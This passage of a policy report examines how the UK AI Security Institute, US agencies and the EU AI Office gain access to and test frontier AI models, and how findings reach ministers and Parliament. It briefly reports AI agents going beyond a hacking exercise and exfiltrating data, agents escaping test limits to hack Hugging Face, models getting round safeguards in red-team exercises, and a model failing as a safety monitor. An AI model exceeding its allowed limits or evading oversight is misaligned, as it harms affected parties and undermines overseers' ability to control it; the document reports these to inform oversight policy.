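AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for longer than the 17 days between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. It lacked the model from 9 September at the latest, so the gap was at least 32 days even if Anthropic handed the model over on the day of the Telegraph's story.

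It is not entirely clear who made the decision. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, presents it as Anthropic's choice, while Butcher says the White House prompted it. The order of the news stories doesn't settle this, because the White House may have made its request well before Politico heard about it. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. That fits a government request better than a company's attempt to avoid an awkward test. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra is also compatible with the American policy if US officials had already reviewed that model.

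AISI kept its staff and funding throughout, but they were not enough to get it access to the model. If the Telegraph is right, AISI got access because a minister lobbied another government. Such lobbying is ordinary work for politicians and the generalists who advise them, so in this case AISI's technical capacity depended partly on their ability to persuade.

### America's voluntary framework

The request came a few months after Trump signed an executive order on testing, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and other agencies create a classified test of how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such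 a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", some of which the government helps choose.

This sequence may explain why AISI had to wait. The order gives the US government access first, and a foreign institute would presumably get access later, with the other partners. But some American organisations already had Mythos 5.1 while AISI was waiting, so the White House seems to have wanted more than a head start for its own testers.

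The agencies met their 1 August deadline for designing the framework, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers or whether it stops companies sharing models with foreign governments. AISI's renewed access therefore depends on a policy that the White House could reverse again without changing any public rule.

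The order also covers only part of the problem. Its test measures hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify. The order also has no provision for checking whether a model has unintended aims.

Giving the NSA the main role avoids some of the staffing problems at the government's civilian AI testing centre, because the NSA already employs skilled hackers and has secure places for them to work. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The civilian centre's parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role under the order, although it had earlier signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major models before and after release.

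The NSA's secrecy has a drawback. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The Federation wants federally funded research centres to do independent assessments and NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. Those centres don't rely on fees from AI companies, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies.

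The Congressional Research Service sees gaps in the framework if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. Refusal may be the least likely of these. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but the administration had already made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Bloomberg also reported that the government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, perhaps as part of the same episode. A company that has been through this has a strong reason to join a voluntary scheme. Conner's article calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

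The administration has since asked for more promises. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). On 15 October a new government task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology (The Next Web, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The task force has told developers they must report security incidents, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. For now, compliance seems to depend on the companies wanting to stay on good terms with the White House.

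### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU has chosen to compel developers by law. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It could use these powers if, for example, it doubted a developer's report that a new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon.

The office can first demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, including the company's test results and a summary of its training data. If those are not enough, or if the EU's scientific panel issues a formal warning, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The company must provide access, which can include source code. Source code alone would reveal little about what a model can do, because its abilities come from the numerical weights set during training. The Act also mentions other technical means of access,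 which might include a version of the model without safeguards.

If the office finds a serious risk, it can use Article 93 to make the company reduce it. In the worst cases, it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The company can instead offer commitments, and Christoph notes that the Commission can make these legally binding, much as it does in competition cases. This lets the office get a fix quickly without spending years proving a breach.

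The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. The 3% limit applies only to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph estimates that it would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The limit is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so it is less severe for a company that is growing very fast. If turnover has tripled since then, the maximum fine is 1% of current turnover.

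The European Commission says the office's first choice, before fines, is to hold "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and developers discuss how the company assesses and reduces its risks. The office held such talks before August too, and the Commission said this would not change. But until August, a developer could give a vague answer and decline to say more. The office can now follow up with a formal demand and fine the company for an incomplete or misleading reply.

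Wilson Sonsini thought it hard to predict how the AI Office would use its powers. The Commission's record with online platforms suggests that investigations could come well before penalties. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph suggests that the AI Office begin by asking every signatory of the EU's code of practice to show how it is keeping its commitments. This seems better than waiting for an accident, because officials could compare the answers and learn what a good one looks like.

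The powers have limits. Unlike drug companies, AI developers don't need approval before releasing a product. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. It is also unclear how much the office could do about a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. A developer must tell the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, but the Commission's strongest threat, removing a model from the European market, would have little effect on a model that isn't offered there. Even where the law allows evaluations, the office's small frontier AI staff can carry out only a limited number.

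### Countries without a frontier company

Most governments have no leading developer at home and no market as large as Europe's. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but belongs to an American company.

These governments can share the work through the ten-member international network of AI institutes, which has produced common guidance on testing. Sharing methods is much easier than sharing models, since a developer that gives one institute an unreleased model hasn't agreed to let the other nine use it. But an institute without access could write a test and ask one with access to run it. AISI's testing software is free, so both could use the same format. The institute that wrote the test would get results without holding the model. In September, however, it would have got nothing from AISI about Mythos 5.1.

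Market access is a weaker tool for a small country than for the EU. Suppose a developer makes a 20% profit on its sales and would have to spend $5 million a year to satisfy one country's testing rules. It would lose money by staying unless it sold at least $25 million a year there. A small country that demanded its own tests might therefore lose the product. If it asked only for documents the company had already prepared for the EU, complying would cost the company almost nothing. Christoph similarly says that regulators elsewhere could build on the EU's information if it proves useful and portable. Governments are also customers, and can ask for test results before they buy.

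A small institute might do better by specialising. Norway could test whether models can disrupt offshore oil platforms, for instance, or India could test whether safeguards that work in English also work in Tamil. A developer may not have the staff to run these tests well and might give access in return for the findings. The institute would still depend on the developer's consent.

Anyone can download an openly released model, test it, remove its safeguards, study its inner workings and keep it for years, and no foreign government can take it back. Criminals can do the same, which makes the model itself a danger. Since the leading open models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, testing them gives a rough idea of what the best closed models could do earlier in the year. It reveals very little about whether Anthropic's safeguards work or whether OpenAI follows its own procedures.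 Even so, for a country starting from nothing, open models are probably the best place to begin. Its researchers can learn the work without anyone's permission, and would then be more useful to a developer or another institute.

### Should Britain legislate?

The most obvious argument for a British regulator with legal powers is that AISI, like the voluntary drugs committee of the 1960s, can examine only what companies choose to give it. A developer that expected a bad result could withhold the model. A voluntary body may also hesitate to publish harsh findings about a company if it needs access to that company's next model, even if nobody makes a threat.

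British ministers have moved some way towards regulation. In October Narayan was preparing to say that frontier AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, and planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As Butcher describes them, the amendments would make companies that run critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, but would not give AISI a right to see a model.

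Such a right would work better when a company is reluctant to give access than when an allied government objects, so it might not have helped much in September. If Anthropic was following a White House request, a British legal duty would have given it a reason to tell Washington that it had no choice. But the US government had already shown that it could block foreign access outright, and Anthropic would almost certainly have obeyed a binding American order, since its headquarters and most of its business are in the United States. Britain could have banned the model from sale, but Anthropic was not yet offering it there.

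The main argument against compulsion is that companies might cooperate less. Anthropic gave AISI a version of Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, and developers try to fix the weaknesses they discuss with AISI's testers. If the testers could also impose fines, a company's lawyers might insist on handing over only the legal minimum and keeping engineers out of the meetings. The mathematical models by McCarty and by Leitner and Yilmaz partly support this worry.

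Drug companies and nuclear operators have worked closely with powerful regulators for decades, so compulsion clearly doesn't end all cooperation. But those companies can't sell the drug or start the reactor until the regulator is satisfied, which gives them a reason to volunteer more than the minimum. A British law that allowed fines but could not delay a release might make companies guarded without putting pressure on them to be helpful. The EU's experience should show fairly soon how serious this risk is. Most of the relevant developers signed its code of practice before the office could fine anyone, and officials will be able to see whether developers' answers in dialogues become shorter once it can.

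Britain could reduce the risk by leaving AISI as a testing body and giving the legal powers to a separate regulator. The regulator could demand a minimum from every developer that sells in Britain, perhaps early notice of a new model, the full test records, and access for AISI to versions with and without safeguards. AISI would keep negotiating for anything beyond that. Companies would still worry that AISI would pass what they told it to the regulator, so the law would have to specify what AISI must share. That might include evidence of a serious and immediate danger. The law would also have to specify what AISI could keep between itself and the developer while they fixed the problem.

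## How technical findings reach ministers and officials

Even with full access to every model, AISI's testers could not delay a release or change a rule. Ministers can, but they rarely read test reports. They usually get an official's short summary of a longer written assessment, and the finding can change along the way.

### From test record to briefing

Suppose an official has two sentences in a minister's weekend papers to summarise AISI's April test of Claude Mythos Preview. The official could write that the model "can take over a company network", but this omits that the simulated network had no defenders. It would also be accurate to write that AISI found "some hacking ability, but the test had important limitations", but a busy minister would probably move on to the next item without learning that no earlier model had completed the attack.

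A better summary would be: "For the first time, a model has taken over a simulated company network from start to finish, in three of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so AISI can't say whether well-protected companies are at risk." This is still two sentences, but writing it requires knowing which facts matter, and an official six weeks into the job may not. AISI should write the summary itself, or at least check it before the minister sees it.

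Some findings are harder to shorten. AISI tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could find safety violations in records of AI behaviour. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that the model missed known violations in 19% of the records, and in 51% when it also saw the written reasoning. An official might reasonably expect the extra information to help, and so assume that somebody had swapped the figures. A briefing that gave only the 19% figure would make AI look like a much better safety monitor than one that gave only the 51% figure.

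### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, skipped most of these steps and sent a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They warned that nobody knows how to ensure a model always does what its developers intend, and that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. They argued that as AI does more of this work, development could speed up while people become less able to monitor it. They believed AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they "remain highly uncertain".

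Some of their evidence came from AISI's own tests. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February was doubling in under five. Over an official's two-year posting, the tasks would become eight times longer at the old rate and at least 28 times longer at the new one.

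The evidence that AI is taking over AI research depends more on the companies' own figures. Faisal cites Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This measures how much the agents ran, which may differ a lot from how much useful research they did. AISI would struggle to check either company's figure from outside.

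The day after the letter was written, Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. The Labour MP Liam Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham kept the words "highly uncertain" but added that the prospect of AI building better AI without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, quoted him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" and did not mention AISI's uncertainty. A Reuters story in The Straits Times then attributed the "a lot closer" remark to AISI, although in the transcript the words are Burnham's own.

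The letter's message had become firmer within a day. Burnham may have had good reasons for his view, since he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday. But readers of the Reuters story couldn't tell which parts came from government testers and which from Burnham after his talks with the companies.

The letter's effect is also hard to judge, but it probably did more to justify Burnham's proposals than to prompt them. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Hackers, probably helped by AI, had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. AISI's directors did not ask for a particular law or budget in either passage that Burnham read out, whereas his proposals included a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and an international agreement called the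 Manchester Compact.

### Close to the prime minister

Since July, the plan has been to put AISI in the prime minister's office. The letter shows the advantage. Burnham used it within a day, whereas the testers who criticised Huawei's code waited years for ministers to act.

Until the end of September, AISI had an even shorter route. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so someone who had helped build the research programme could explain a result to him directly. Leung then stepped back from these two full-time jobs for personal reasons, becoming AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The government had yet to name a new adviser to the prime minister. A route that depends on one person can disappear when that person's circumstances change, although the letter suggests that AISI could still reach Burnham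 without this one.

AISI has also tried to prepare the officials in between. Peter Wallich, a former adviser there, told GovInsider that training he developed with a colleague had reached over 400 civil servants. He also said exercises in attacking AI models had shown the models getting around safeguards "in ways institutions were not fully expecting". Watching a safeguard fail probably teaches an official more than reading that safeguards are imperfect. There is no public evidence yet that the training has changed a decision. If trainees spend two years in each post, about half will have changed posts within a year of the training, although some will take what they learned to departments that know less about AI.

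Being close to ministers can make it harder to publish bad news, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) has a good record of doing so. It published its *Incident Report* on 4 August, a week after its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI disclosed that agents had gone beyond the hacking exercise in ten of 122 runs across several models. The November letter is weaker evidence of independence, because Burnham asked AISI to publish it and the letter supported what he wanted to say. Publishing a finding that embarrassed him, perhaps about a model his government had just bought, would be stronger evidence.

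### CAISSI and the White House

American testers have also moved closer to the president. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move from the Commerce Department to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce and wanted CAISSI's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story published by ABC News, that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

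Supporters say the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which is plausible. Kratsios had already told lawmakers that CAISSI needed more resources, and he could argue for them more convincingly if he relied on its work. AISI's extra money in October also came after ministers decided to move it closer to the prime minister, though they might have given it the money anyway.

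Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that it has, but evidence would be hard to find because CAISI had stopped publishing its safety reports by August. The planned move can't fully explain why, since the reports stopped at least two months before news of the move. But in about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre, so they may have had influence over it well before the reports stopped.

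Cairncross's office was reportedly behind the September request that companies keep new models from British testers. CAISSI staff who report to him may therefore hesitate to share a worrying result with AISI, even when sharing it would benefit both governments.

An informal reporting line is worse than a formal one, since nobody has to record who asked for a change to a report. In its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), the campaign group ControlAI proposed replacing the centre with an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department, with permanent legal authority. That would make its duties clearer, but a well-established agency can still lose staff, as the FDA did in 2025. It would be simpler to require the centre to publish every finding within, say, 60 days of sending it to the White House, with a note wherever officials had removed something for security. CAISSI could then work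 closely with the president's advisers without letting them decide what the public learns.

### Questions from Parliament

MPs have struggled to get answers from AISI too. Byrne chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, which asked in July to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI, business and work. On 7 September, Byrne wrote to de Zoete to complain that AISI had not confirmed the meeting for almost two months (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). AISI had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote, and asked for a reply within eight days.

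AISI took nearly two months to offer a committee a date, whereas Burnham used AISI's letter within a day. The government was abolishing AISI's parent department that July, which may explain some of the delay. A testing body inside government will naturally put ministers first, but MPs need to hear from the testers directly to notice when a minister has overstated or ignored a finding.

Three days before Byrne's complaint, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, put questions to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Onwurah asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked how Matt Clifford could chair ARIA, a public research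 funder, while taking a lobbying job at Anthropic. Asking these questions doesn't require a PhD, and a minister would find them hard to answer with general remarks about safety.

Byrne got a less precise answer in November. He pointed out to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would accept the government's principles. Burnham described his conversations with the companies and said even people in the labs were becoming worried. An MP who had met AISI's testers might have known which redactions to ask about next.

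### What generalists add

The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions shows that much remains to be decided after testing ends. Under the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, providers of essential services such as energy and water will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and some will face tougher fines. After the attack, ministers promised to review whether the rules should also cover government services.

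AISI can tell ministers and officials how quickly AI's hacking skills are improving, but not whether a small agency could meet the deadline, or whether fining a department would achieve anything when the money would only move between public budgets. Lawyers, Treasury officials and people who have run public services are better placed to answer those questions. They are also better placed to advise on how to divide the extra £500 million in the Budget, which has to cover frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, because a tester knows what another £10 million of testing might find but not whether a hospital needs the money more.

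Ministers also need the public to accept what they do. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reports that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account for "a bit of resilience" against attacks. The advice may be sensible, but it could frighten people, and some can't easily open another account. An official who has dealt with floods or a bank failure probably has better instincts about this than someone who trains AI models.

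When officials weigh costs, they can also end up hiding a finding from ministers, as they did with the risks of BT's Huawei contract. Generalists should present the costs alongside the testers' finding so that a minister can see both.

### Is political will the real obstacle?

Some campaigners think governments already know enough to act. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, treats the problem as a lack of courage rather than a lack of power. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. If these campaigners are right, hiring more testers would mostly produce more reports that politicians don't act on.

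Britain's response to the letter gives this view some support. A serious warning reached the prime minister quickly and mostly intact, yet he only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help, and did not announce a legal right for AISI to examine a model. Fischer-Nielsen (2026) notes in the Danish newspaper article *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* that Burnham's government had pursued a laxer AI policy than the rest of Europe. But Burnham was seeking an international agreement first, and after only a few days it is too soon to judge him.

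Soon after the Fukushima disaster, Japanese politicians created a stronger nuclear regulator, but more than three years later its inspectors were still poorly trained. Before the disaster, a lack of will seems to have mattered more than a lack of expertise, because the regulators already understood the tsunami danger.

A law can also fail because too few people are available to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed American framework that would require the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. On its present budget, CAISI could probably examine only about two threats at a time, so if two developers submitted models at once, one might well be released without evaluation.

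Whether better testing or more willing ministers would help more depends on the country. Suppose a government's testers catch 80% of real dangers, its briefings convey 70% of those to ministers, and ministers act on 30% of the dangers conveyed. The government then acts on about 17% of all dangers. Perfect testing would raise this to only 21%, while doubling the ministers' willingness to act would raise it to 34%. If instead the testers catch 20% and ministers act 80% of the time, with the same briefings, the government acts on about 11% of dangers. Doubling what the testers catch would then raise this to 22%, while making ministers certain to act would raise it to only 14%.

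Ministers find it easier to confront a company when they have evidence they can defend, and testers are more likely to join a government that uses their work. Some people in the industry want governments to build capacity before they need it. In July, according to IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for the US government to become able to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A president who decided to slow that research would need people who could tell whether companies were complying.

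The best comparison over the next year or two will probably be between AISI in London, which has more technical staff for frontier AI, and the EU AI Office in Brussels, which has legal powers that AISI lacks. If the office gets companies to fix problems that AISI found but couldn't force them to fix, that will support the campaigners' view. If it accepts weak answers because nobody there can see what is wrong with them, its legal powers will have done little to make up for its lack of expertise.
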